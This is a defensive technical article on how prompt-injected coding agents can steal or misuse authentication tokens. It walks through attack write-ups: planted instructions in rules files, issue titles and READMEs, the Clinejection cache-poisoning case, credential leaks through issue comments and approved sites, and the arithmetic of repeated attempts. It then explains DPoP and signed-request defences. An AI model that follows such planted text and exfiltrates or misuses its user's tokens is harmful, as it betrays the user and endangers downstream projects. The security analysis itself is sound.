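# Preventing prompt-injected AI agents from stealing or misusing authentication tokens

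## Tokens, agents with a shell, and prompt injection

An authentication token is a piece of data that a server accepts as proof of the right to act. A browser that stays logged in overnight relies on one, and so does a developer's computer when it uploads code without asking for a password. For most purposes whoever can use the token can use the account behind it, which is why thieves go after tokens as eagerly as passwords. (Engineers also use the word "token" for the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Those text tokens have nothing to do with authentication.)

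AI agents that run shell commands give thieves a new way to steal or misuse tokens. A shell is a text interface through which a person or a program starts other programs on a computer. An agent with a shell can do most of what its user can do on that computer, including actions that require the user's tokens. The agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as web pages and bug reports. If a stranger uses that text to take control of the agent, they can make it send them a token or use the token directly from the user's computer. Engineers designed many existing defences to stop a thief who has copied a token and tries to use it from another machine. It is much less clear how well those defences work against a hijacked agent that is already inside the user's logged-in environment.

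### How a coding agent works

A language model can only take in and produce text, so a coding agent pairs it with a harness, an ordinary program that can open files and run other programs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness sends the model a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, the current directory and the user's request. The model responds with a request to run a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call.

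The model only proposes commands, but when they run, they normally run under the user's own account. makandra's *Claude Code Sandbox*, a developers' note on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes this as the default for that agent's shell tool. Users who want tighter limits can switch on a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files the commands may touch and which servers they may contact. However, Bolin points out that the sandbox in Codex covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that the user connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to link agents to outside services, have to supply their own guardrails.

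### OAuth in one example

Many tokens come from OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), the draft of the standard's next version, gives the example of a bank customer who wants a financial management service to see her transactions. Without OAuth, she would give the service her banking password. The service would have to store it, could do far more with it than read transactions, and would keep that access until she changed the password.

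OAuth has four parties. The customer is the user, or "resource owner", and the financial service is the client. The bank runs an authorization server, which issues tokens, and a resource server, which holds the transactions and accepts tokens. The client sends the customer to the authorization server, where she logs in and approves the request. The authorization server then gives the client a temporary code, which the client exchanges for an access token and attaches that token to each request to the resource server. The client never sees her password. The token has a scope, the set of actions it permits, so a read-only token lets the service view transactions but not change anything.

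Access tokens usually expire quickly. The one in the sample response in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) lasts an hour. So that the customer doesn't have to log in every hour, the authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can trade for a new access token when the old one expires. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server. A thief would usually prefer the refresh token, because they could keep trading it for new access tokens.

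In OAuth, the authorization server decides only once, when it issues the token, what the client may do. If the token itself records that decision, Hardt and colleagues explain, the resource server only has to validate the token and needn't work through the policy again at each request. This matters for hijacked agents because it means no step in the protocol checks whose purpose a later request serves.

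### Bearer tokens

Most access tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that works equally well for anyone who has it, without requiring the holder to prove control of a cryptographic key.

The keys that developers paste into their tools mostly behave this way too, whether or not OAuth produced them. A typical example is the personal access token from GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* tells users to treat these tokens like passwords, and on the command line users enter the token in place of a password. They also enter a username, but GitHub doesn't use it for authentication, so the token is enough. An older "classic" token can access every repository (a project's code and its history) that its owner can. GitHub recommends newer "fine-grained" tokens, which the owner can restrict to particular repositories, but some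 jobs still require a classic token.

Bearer tokens are popular because any tool that can send a line of text can use one. Bound, or "sender-constrained", tokens require more of the software at both ends, because every client must hold a key and sign with it, and the server must check that proof.

### Where tokens sit on a working machine

Tools need ready access to their tokens, so a developer's machine usually holds many of them. Some are in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Others are in configuration files. Git, the program that developers use to track and upload code, can read a GitHub token from a plain text file before every request. Browsers also store login cookies, which are ordinarily bearer tokens. A website issues these small pieces of data at login and accepts them on later visits.

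Any program the user starts can access nearly all of this, because operating systems have traditionally isolated users from each other but not one user's programs from each other. For example, the Windows service that encrypted Chrome's cookies kept out other users of the machine but, as Google acknowledged in *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024), did not protect against a malicious program running as the logged-in user. Google therefore tied the encryption to the application's identity, much as Keychain, the macOS store for secrets, does. Malware then has to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome, which is harder and more conspicuous, but possible. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) still held that software alone can't reliably prevent cookie theft on any operating system once sophisticated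 malware has got onto the machine.

An agent's shell commands start with much the same access as that malware, since they also run as the user. Harness makers have restricted this access somewhat. According to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026), Codex by default passes its own environment variables to the commands it runs, except those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in the name. This filter misses any secret whose name contains none of those words. When it removes a secret that a tool needs, the tool fails with an authentication error that doesn't indicate the cause, which gives users a reason to turn the filter off. According to makandra, Claude Code's sandbox limits writing to the project directory but by default leaves the user's whole home directory readable, including most configuration files. Anthropic warns in its guide to deploying Claude Code that even read-only access to a code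 directory can expose credentials, so limiting reads to the project wouldn't remove the risk either.

Key agents work differently. (Here "agent" has an older meaning, a background helper program with no AI in it.) The best known, ssh-agent, holds the private keys a developer uses to log in to other machines. According to an older edition of its manual, OpenSSH's *ssh-agent.1*, ssh-agent never hands over a private key, but performs the operation that needs the key and returns the result. A program that the user starts therefore can't get a copy of the key from ssh-agent, but it can usually get ssh-agent to use the key for it. The current manual, OpenSSH's *ssh-agent(1)*, describes the local connection point to ssh-agent as "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user", and unless the user sets a time limit, the keys stay available for as long as ssh-agent runs.

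### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads text as data and then follows it as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. In the early cases, the attacker was usually the user, trying to get a chatbot to break its rules. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attackers who never interact with the system directly and instead plant text where the system will read it. They named this indirect prompt injection and gave the first demonstrations on real applications. One was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. It followed instructions on the page even when the user couldn't see them. They also demonstrated the attack on code-completion tools, where the text can arrive inside code that a developer has imported from a repository.

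Greshake and colleagues compared a model that processes untrusted text to a computer that runs untrusted code, and listed credential theft among the likely consequences. In 2023 the credential theft was largely a prediction, since Bing Chat could search and converse but could not run shell commands. Tests and incidents with coding agents have since confirmed it.

When Codex printed the README, the agent loop put the file's contents into the same prompt as the user's request. Anthropic also uses a README to illustrate the danger, warning that Claude Code may incorporate unusual instructions from the file into its actions. Harnesses label the parts of a prompt with roles, which Bolin lists in order of priority, starting with the system's instructions. These labels guide the model but don't prevent it from acting on a sentence in a file.

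In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. SQL injection is an older attack in which visitors to a website enter database commands into a form. Developers can prevent it by sending the visitor's input to the database in a way that ensures it never runs as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard because they predict the next text token from all the text so far, with no inherent distinction between instructions and data. Training a model to favour genuine instructions, or marking the untrusted parts of a prompt, makes a successful attack less likely but still possible. This argument is based on how current models work and might not hold for a different design. Anthropic's current advice is consistent with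 it, since the company designs its models to resist injection but still recommends other layers of defence around them.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers to treat prompt injection as a case of a much older problem, the confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare wanted its compiler to record usage statistics in a file in the compiler's own directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the billing records. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler write to it because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

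Nobody had tampered with the compiler, and its code worked as its programmers intended. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with both the user's authority and its own, with no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using for which file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler such a reference, which they could do only for a file they had permission to write to.

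Coding agents are deputies too. For example, an agent might triage issues for a public software project, where anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, which is a bug report or a request. The agent reads each new issue, searches for duplicates, runs the code to check whether the bug is real, adds labels and posts a reply. It works in a shell on the machine of a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, and uses the maintainer's classic personal access token. The token's scope covers private repositories, and it is stored where command-line tools can find it. A stranger who opens an issue only has the authority to post text on a public page, but the agent that reads the issue can act on every repository the maintainer can reach.

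The maintainer's token is available to every command the agent runs, no matter who prompted it, much like the Tymshare compiler's permission applied to every file in its directory, no matter who had named the file. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", and advises designers to assume that an attacker could do whatever the agent's tools can do. The maintainer can still limit the agent's authority, the other half of Hardy's diagnosis, by not giving a program that sorts bug reports access to all their private code.

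### Exfiltration and in-session misuse

Suppose an issue contains text that takes over the triage agent. The agent may exfiltrate the maintainer's token by sending it to a server the attacker controls. The attacker can then use the token from any machine at any time, even if the maintainer stops the agent or deletes the issue. Access lasts until the token expires or someone revokes it, and GitHub permits personal access tokens that never expire.

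Alternatively, the attacker can leave the token where it is and have the agent use it, which is called in-session misuse. The agent might copy part of a private repository into its public reply, or alter the code of another project the maintainer works on. The requests reach GitHub from the usual machine with the right token, as part of a trusted session, which is a logged-in environment whose requests the server accepts as the user's or the agent's own. Private code can leak this way without the token moving, so a defence that only guards against copying the token has nothing to detect. However, the attacker can act only through the agent, with the tools it has, and only while it is running and complying.

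A defence can stop either theft or misuse of a token without stopping the other. If the triage agent uploads code with a key held in ssh-agent, a hijacker can't extract the key from ssh-agent but can still make the triage agent upload whatever the hijacker likes.

Security engineers knew the distinction before coding agents existed. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a standard for bound tokens by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, draws it for web applications under cross-site scripting, an attack that runs hostile code inside a page the user has open. Such code can steal a token and use it independently of the application. Binding makes the stolen token useless by itself, provided that nobody can extract the private key. But the hostile code can also use the token through the application, which has access to the signing key. Fett and colleagues saw "most likely no feasible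 defense" against this at the application layer except to prevent cross-site scripting in general, and they left the threat outside the standard's scope. Web developers have well-tried methods for preventing cross-site scripting. The triage agent's maintainer would have to prevent prompt injection in general, which isn't possible if David C is right.

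## How prompt injection has reached tokens in tests and real cases

David C's argument implies that some injections will always succeed, but we can't infer from it how many will, or how often a successful one reaches a token. Researchers began measuring this on coding agents in 2025, and real attacks have since provided some evidence too.

### The AIShellJack tests

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested two popular code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Their testing program, AIShellJack, plants hostile instructions in a software project, has a coding agent work on the project, and records the commands the agent runs.

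The instructions went into a rules file, which describes a project's conventions to an agent, such as how to name files. Developers often download these files from strangers, and agents treat the contents as guidance. Liu and colleagues wrote 314 payloads (hostile texts) covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' methods. Most payloads described an action in neutral technical language, without spelling out a command, and left the agent to work out how to do it.

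When Cursor chose the model automatically, the agent ran commands that matched the attacker's aim in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. On the one project that Liu and colleagues used to compare editors, the rate with Claude 4 Sonnet was 69.1% for Cursor and 52.2% for Copilot. Copilot's rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro was 41.1%, so both the editor and the model affected the rate.

Cursor's average attack success rate across five projects was 68.2% for the 39 payloads in the catalogue's "credential access" category and 55.6% for exfiltration, though the latter had only nine payloads. Neither figure measures token theft, because the credential category also includes recording keystrokes and guessing passwords, and Liu and colleagues counted a success whenever the agent ran a matching command, even if the command found nothing. When they checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successful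 attacks had done everything intended. The 14 payloads most relevant to tokens told the agent to look for unprotected credentials on the machine, for example in files or the command history. In the comparison project, Cursor complied with 13 of them when it chose its own model, and Copilot complied with 8 or 11, depending on the model.

Both editors ran commands without asking the user, which gave the attacker one advantage. Liu and colleagues defend this set-up as common practice among developers. They also tested whether the agent would write the harmful action into the project's code, where it would run the next time the developer started the program. Cursor did so in 277 of 314 tests. A developer who approves every terminal command by hand could still miss the added code.

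In other respects the tests may have understated the danger. The payloads used undisguised plain language, and Liu and colleagues ran each test only once, whereas a real attacker controls the wording and can keep adjusting it. The wording mattered a great deal. On a set of 20 payloads, changing how the text framed the request cut successes from 15 to one or none, while other changes raised them to 19. The task the developer had given the agent made little difference.

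*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (May 2026), a follow-up by the AIShellJack team, argues that such consistent results across languages, editors and models point to a flaw in the architecture rather than in any one product. But a range of 41% to 84% isn't very consistent, and the team tested models from the first half of 2025. The results are best read as a record of how exposed coding agents were when they first became popular.

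### Injection rates in 2026 models

Newer models resist injection much better. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's testing, reports no successes in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. The same model was far weaker when it worked through a graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure had reached 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

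The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 followed in June. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card, reports a success rate of 0.41% for injections in coding tasks, against 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In these tests the attacker could adapt and had 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic says Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, but describes its overall resistance to malicious attacks as broadly comparable to that of earlier models.

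These numbers can't be compared directly with AIShellJack's because the attacks and the definitions of success were different. For the same reason, the rise from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 2.09% for Opus 4.8 doesn't show that the later model was worse at resisting attacks. Still, a coding agent that followed most planted instructions in 2025 would be far more vulnerable to them than its successors in 2026.

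Independent tests have been less reassuring than the cards. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether a command may run without the user's approval. Willison (2026) reports that malware started in some of the runs. In a few of those, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but the classifier that had let the process start blocked the command to end it. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and keeping home directories, SSH keys and cloud credentials out of it, and Willison agrees.

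### Repeated attempts

An attacker who wants a token needs to succeed only once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that a failure tells us nothing about the next attempt's chances. The probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 in the graphical setting, the attacker's success rate more than quadrupled, from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, predicts 86% after ten and near certainty after 200, so it overstates the danger here. The attempts were evidently not independent, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others, and an attack that had failed fifty times in one of those was likely to keep failing.

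The same arithmetic applies to much lower rates. If the 0.41% for Fable 5 is the chance per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 56%. For Opus 4.8, at 2.09%, the result would be 98.5%. A fivefold improvement in the model is worth having, but against a patient attacker it brings the risk down from near certainty to slightly more than a coin toss. (If Anthropic instead counted the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the 0.41% already includes the repetition, and the position is much better.)

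Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. Someone who tries once against each of a thousand agents, with a 0.41% chance of success each time, can expect about four successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Opening an issue on GitHub is free, and the owner of a busy project can't easily tell a failed injection from an ordinary bad bug report.

### Clinejection

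The first disclosed case involved an agent much like the triage agent described earlier. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a Claude agent to answer new issues in their GitHub repository. The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs on GitHub's machines. The security researcher Adnan Khan reports in *Clinejection* that a stranger could take over this agent through the title of an issue.

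Anyone with a GitHub account could supply the text. The agent could run shell commands, write files and browse the web. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, the model, Claude Opus 4.5, followed the planted instruction every time.

Cline had somewhat limited the agent's access. Its GitHub token had restricted permissions, and the only other secret in the job was a key for Anthropic's service. The tokens for publishing new versions of Cline belonged to a separate nightly job. But the two jobs shared a cache of downloaded files, which GitHub Actions keeps to save time. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could tamper with the cache, and the nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens were for test versions of Cline, but they could also publish full releases. Two of the three services Cline published through tie a token to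 the publisher rather than to a particular extension. The third, the JavaScript package registry npm, ties it to a package, and Cline used the same package for test versions and full releases.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no reply to several messages, and published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage agent the same day, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and began replacing its tokens. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked every publishing token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February someone used the npm token that was still valid to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

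That version also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on users' machines without their consent. The release was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times, according to Particle News' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*. Plushcap's *Unauthorized Cline CLI npm publish on February 17, 2026* (2026), which summarizes the company's own account, adds that the editor extensions were unaffected and that the release contained no malicious code. However, an attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

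Khan could not prove how the attacker had obtained the token, but saw signs of cache tampering between 31 January and 3 February and thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concluded that the attacker had found Khan's test material before Khan published the findings and had used the injection to steal the secrets.

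Cline shut down the vulnerable agent eight days before the attacker published anything, but this made no difference because the token had already been exfiltrated. Cline has since changed its publishing job to request a short-lived token each time through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a protocol that lets a job prove its identity to another service, so there is no long-lived npm token to steal.

### The 0DIN demonstration

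Clinejection began with an agent on GitHub's machines, but *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) shows how an attack could begin with one on a developer's own computer. Hall and Engelbrecht work for 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. In their scenario, a developer asks Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running, and the project's author gets a shell on the developer's machine.

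The attacker here is whoever published the repository, and they only need to persuade someone to open it, for instance by linking to it in a job advertisement or a tutorial. The agent worked with the developer's full authority. According to Hall and Engelbrecht, the attack would have exposed everything in the environment variables, including keys for Anthropic and Amazon's cloud service and a GitHub token. The attacker could also have left a way to return later.

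No file in the repository contained malicious code. Claude Code followed the project's setup instructions, hit an ordinary-looking error and applied the fix given in the error message. The fix fetched and ran something from outside the repository, which Claude Code never examined. A better-trained model might not have helped much, since none of the text it read was suspicious. A hurried human developer could easily have done the same, so the demonstration is as much about running strangers' code as about prompt injection. Here, though, the agent took every step without the developer seeing any of it.

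This was a demonstration, so nobody was harmed. Hall and Engelbrecht do not report any change by Anthropic. They recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including scripts it calls and anything those scripts download.

### Coding agents in their makers' own repositories

Anthropic offers Claude Code as a ready-made component for GitHub Actions, and several researchers broke into it in 2026. RyotaK's *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker take over any repository using Anthropic's workflow, including Anthropic's own, just by opening an issue. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, the agent could read the credentials that its job used to request an OIDC token and post them in the issue. Anyone who had those credentials could exchange them for a token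 with full write access to the repository. Thousands of other projects download the component from Anthropic's repository, so the damage could have spread to them too.

Anthropic fixed the central problem within four days of RyotaK's report in January and made further changes during the spring. RyotaK notes that attackers had exploited variants of these misconfigurations before the article appeared in June.

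Cline's remedy of requesting a fresh token for each job removes the long-lived secret, but an agent running in a job with permission to request tokens can still request one for an attacker. The remedy protects Cline only as long as no job with that permission runs an agent that reads text from outsiders.

Microsoft's security researchers found another way to get at the same component's secrets. When Claude Code processed untrusted content from GitHub, it could expose the secrets of the job it ran in (*Securing CI/CD in an agentic world*, 2026). Anthropic released a fix on 5 May 2026.

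In August, at the Black Hat security conference, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. According to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, he tested each agent in its maker's own repository with the default settings so that no vendor could blame a careless customer. Meged traced all three failures to the same pattern, in which an early step marks something as safe and a later component relies on that mark to do more than the early check covered.

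Claude Code took the longest to repair. Meged found three flaws in succession, each after Anthropic had patched the last. In the first attack, text in a GitHub issue led the agent to run the attacker's code, which could read files and steal GitHub and Anthropic credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). A later flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2026-54316, involved Claude Code's tool for reading web pages. The tool could visit certain sites without asking, including Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that the approval covered every page on the site, including pages an attacker had put there. A hijacked agent could leak files or environment variables through its pattern of requests to those pages, though the attacker still needed a way to get hostile text to the agent. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163, and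 users on the standard settings received the fix automatically, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594* (2026).

Google's advisory on Gemini CLI, published in April as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Attackers could run their own code by bypassing both the agent's check on whether to trust a folder and its list of allowed tools. Google tightened both. It also changed how the program decides whether to trust a folder when no human is present, and warned that this might break some existing workflows.

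Anyone who could open a public issue could supply the text for Codex, as for the other two products. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that, across the three products, attacks could run the attacker's code, steal credentials and modify the repository. Meged's attacks were demonstrations, but they targeted defaults that many other projects had adopted.

### Three shared conditions

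Microsoft's researchers argued that their finding represents a whole class of threats. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions (2026), any agent is exposed if it receives untrusted input, can read sensitive data and can communicate externally. The other cases fit this description, but for tokens the last two conditions need to be somewhat broader to cover misuse within a session as well as exfiltration.

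The first condition is that the agent reads untrusted text, which is often part of its job. Cline's agent, for example, was meant to read messages from strangers. A project can limit who may trigger its agent, but a triage agent that ignores newcomers misses many of the bug reports it should handle. Arent, in notes on Meged's talk, writes that untrusted text comes from ordinary places such as issues and Slack messages, and that nobody reviews what these agents read or approves each action. A developer working alone has more choice about which repositories to open, but the repository in the 0DIN demonstration looked harmless.

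The second condition, that the agent can read or use a token, is harder to assess than it looks. Cline's triage job itself held only a restricted GitHub token and one Anthropic key. The publishing tokens came within reach only because another job trusted files that the triage job could change. Working out which tokens a hijacked agent could reach therefore requires tracing everything the agent can write to and which more privileged programs will later read it. Designers have since tried to remove this condition by keeping tokens in a separate program that the agent can't read.

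The third condition is that the agent has a way to send data out or is permitted to take a harmful action. Blocking connections to unknown servers does not prevent every leak. In RyotaK's case, the stolen credentials could be leaked in a comment on the issue, and a triage agent has to be able to post comments. In the Hugging Face case, the data left through a site that Anthropic had approved. Any permitted action whose effects a stranger can observe might also leak data.

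An attacker can misuse a token during the agent's session without having a way to send it out. If the agent in Anthropic's repository had been allowed to change the code, an attacker could have made it insert malicious code without stealing any credentials.

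## Signing each request: DPoP tokens

DPoP is an OAuth standard for bound tokens. It requires the client to sign a short statement about every request, which shows that the client holds the right private key. Fett and colleagues published it in September 2023 as RFC 9449, a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). They wanted a method for applications that run in a web page, where certificates, the older way to bind a token, are awkward for users. They also thought it well suited to programs installed on a user's device, which include most coding agents.

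### From key pair to signed request

The client first makes a key pair. It keeps the private key, which it uses to sign, and shares the public key, which lets others check its signatures but not forge them. The client then asks the authorization server for a token in the usual OAuth way, but attaches a DPoP proof, a small signed record that contains the public key. The server checks the signature and issues an access token tied to that key, giving the token's type as "DPoP" in its response. If the type is "Bearer" instead, the token isn't tied to the key, and a client that relies on that protection must discard the response.

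Each time the client uses the token, it signs a new proof that describes that particular request, and sends the two together. The resource server checks the proof and compares the public key in it with the key that the token belongs to. To find out which key that is, it either reads a hash of the key from the token itself or asks the authorization server. (A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice construct different data with the same fingerprint.)

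A DPoP proof shows only that someone used the private key to sign a description of the request. Permission to access anything still comes from the token.

### The fields of a proof

Each field lets the server answer a different question about the request.

| Field | What it contains | Question it answers for the server |
|---|---|---|
| jwk | The client's public key | Which key should verify this signature? |
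| jti | An identifier that the client uses only once | Has this proof arrived before? |
| htm | The request's method, such as GET to read or POST to submit | Is the proof for this kind of request? |
| htu | The address of the request, without the query string | Is the proof for this address? |
| iat | The time at which the client says it made the proof | Is the proof recent? |
| ath | A hash of the access token | Does the proof belong with this token? |
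| nonce | An unpredictable value that the server recently supplied | Did the client sign after the server supplied this value? |

The ath field appears only in proofs that accompany an access token, since a client asking for its first token has nothing to hash. The client calculates it as

ath = base64url(SHA-256(access token)),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and base64url is a way to write the result in ordinary characters. This prevents anyone from moving a proof from one token to another. For example, a client might hold tokens for two users under the same key. Without ath, someone who captured a proof made for the first user's token could attach it to the second user's.

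The nonce field appears only if the server has requested one. Every proof also has one field that names the signing algorithm and another that marks the record as a DPoP proof. The second field stops an attacker from passing off a signature the client made for another purpose as a DPoP proof.

### The twelve checks

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks that a server must make, in any order. Four concern the proof's form. The request must have no more than one DPoP header, the header must contain a single well-formed record, the record must have every required field, and its type must be correct.

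The server also makes three checks on the key and signature. The signing algorithm must be one that the server accepts and must use a key pair, not a secret that both sides share. The signature must verify with the public key in the proof, and the proof must not contain the client's private key.

To tie the proof to the request, the server checks that the method and address in the proof match those of the request it received. It then checks that the proof is recent, using the creation time and, if the server supplied one, the nonce. When the proof comes with an access token, the twelfth check requires that the ath field equal the token's hash and that the key in the proof be the one the token is bound to.

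None of the twelve checks requires the server to look up whether it has seen the jti before. Fett and colleagues describe that lookup as very strong protection against replay, but leave it optional because it isn't always feasible, for example when a large service runs on many machines that don't share a record of the jti values they've seen.

### A worked example

The standard includes sample messages that show how the fields fit together. In the example, a client sends a POST request for a token to an authorization server at 17:50:16 UTC on 4 July 2019. The proof contains the request method, the server's token address, the time in seconds since the start of 1970 (1562262616) and a public key whose hash begins 0ZcOCORZ. The server replies with an access token that begins Kz~8mXK1 and lasts 2,677 seconds, or about 45 minutes.

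Two seconds later, the client uses the token to request a protected page from a resource server. It signs a new proof containing the identifier e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB, the method GET, the page's address, the time 1562262618 and an ath value that begins with fUHyO2r2. The resource server hashes the token it received and gets the same value as ath. It then hashes the key in the proof and gets a value beginning with 0ZcOCORZ, which matches the key on record for this token. The method, address and time are also correct, so the server returns the page.

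Suppose a thief has copied the token but not the private key. If the thief sends the token alone, a server that supports DPoP must refuse it, even if the thief presents it as a bearer token. The thief can also make a new key pair and sign a proof with it. That proof will pass most of the checks, including the one on ath, which the thief can pass by hashing the stolen token. But the new key's hash won't match the one on record, so the server refuses the request. The standard's sample refusal gives the reason as "Invalid DPoP key binding".

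A thief who captures both the token and the client's proof can resend the same request unchanged. Servers should accept a proof only for some seconds or minutes after its creation, so a repeat half an hour later should fail even though the token is still valid. If the repeat comes five seconds later, the server will serve the page again unless it has recorded the proof's ID, e1j3V_bKic8-LAEB, and so recognises the repeat.

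The captured proof doesn't work at any address other than the one in its htu field. A client has to reveal its token to every resource server it uses, and a fake or compromised one could try the token and proof at another server. The second server would refuse them because the address wouldn't match. This protection is useful for an agent that connects to many outside services through MCP.

In all these cases the thief lacks the private key, which DPoP leaves the client to protect. If the client stores the key in a file next to the token, a hijacked agent that can read the token can probably read the key too, and an attacker with both can sign valid proofs on any machine. Storing the key in hardware that never releases it would prevent this, but hostile code inside the client could still get proofs signed while the client is online.

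### What the signature leaves out

A DPoP proof covers the request's method, its address and, through a hash, the access token. It doesn't cover the query string (the part of the address after a question mark, which often contains search terms or filters), the other headers, or the body, which holds whatever the client is submitting. If GitHub used DPoP, for example, the proof for the triage agent's reply to an issue would be valid whatever the reply said, because the text would normally be in the body.

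Fett and colleagues chose to sign just enough of each request to tie the proof to it, and to rely on TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, to stop outsiders from altering the rest. Programs between the client and the server can change the form of an HTTP message without changing its meaning, so a signature over the whole message would fail unless both ends first converted it to the same standard form.

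But TLS protects only one connection at a time. *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421) points out that a request may pass over several connections, for instance when a gateway decrypts it and sends it on. A compromised gateway could change the body of a request without invalidating its DPoP proof.

RFC 9421 lets the client sign any parts of a message, including the query string and individual headers. The client puts these parts into a standard form before signing them, so the signature stays valid after harmless changes, such as reordering the headers. To cover the body, the client puts a hash of it in a header and signs that header.

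RFC 9421 is a general tool, and Backman and colleagues warn that it isn't a complete security system. Each application has to specify which parts the client must sign, how the server finds the right key and which algorithms it accepts. RFC 9421 doesn't protect the body unless the server requires a signature over it.

*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a client using a token must sign the request method, the full URL including its query string, and the header that contains the token. Signing a hash of the request body, if there is one, is recommended but not required. The server must reject old signatures, with a suggested limit of 30 seconds, and any nonce it has already seen within that time. This makes replay detection compulsory, whereas DPoP leaves it optional. The client generates the nonce itself, so the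 nonce does the same job as DPoP's jti and doesn't show that the client signed recently.

These rules are still at an early stage. Richer and colleagues last updated their text in July 2026, and it remains an individual draft.

If the triage agent's client signed the body of each reply, a gateway could no longer alter the text unnoticed. The signature wouldn't help against a prompt injection, because the hijacker changes the text before the client signs it.

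### Proofs prepared in advance

The client sets the time in a DPoP proof, so whoever controls the client can date a proof in the future. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs future-dated proofs on a bank computer, copies them to another machine and uses them there later, bypassing the bank's audit controls. The private key never leaves the bank's computer, so a valid proof no longer shows the server that the sender has the key.

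Server nonces prevent this because the employee can't predict them. A server that requires a nonce rejects any request without one and includes a new value in the rejection. The client signs a fresh proof containing that value and tries again. It keeps using the same nonce until the server supplies another. When the server stops accepting a nonce, every proof that contains it becomes useless, and nobody can have prepared proofs with the next one. After giving a client a nonce, the server must reject proofs that lack one, or an attacker could avoid the restriction by omitting the nonce.

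The server can accept the same nonce many times, as long as it uses the jti, each proof's unique ID, to catch repeated proofs. It can also put its own clock time in the nonce and use that to judge a proof's age. This helps honest clients too, since their clocks are sometimes badly wrong.

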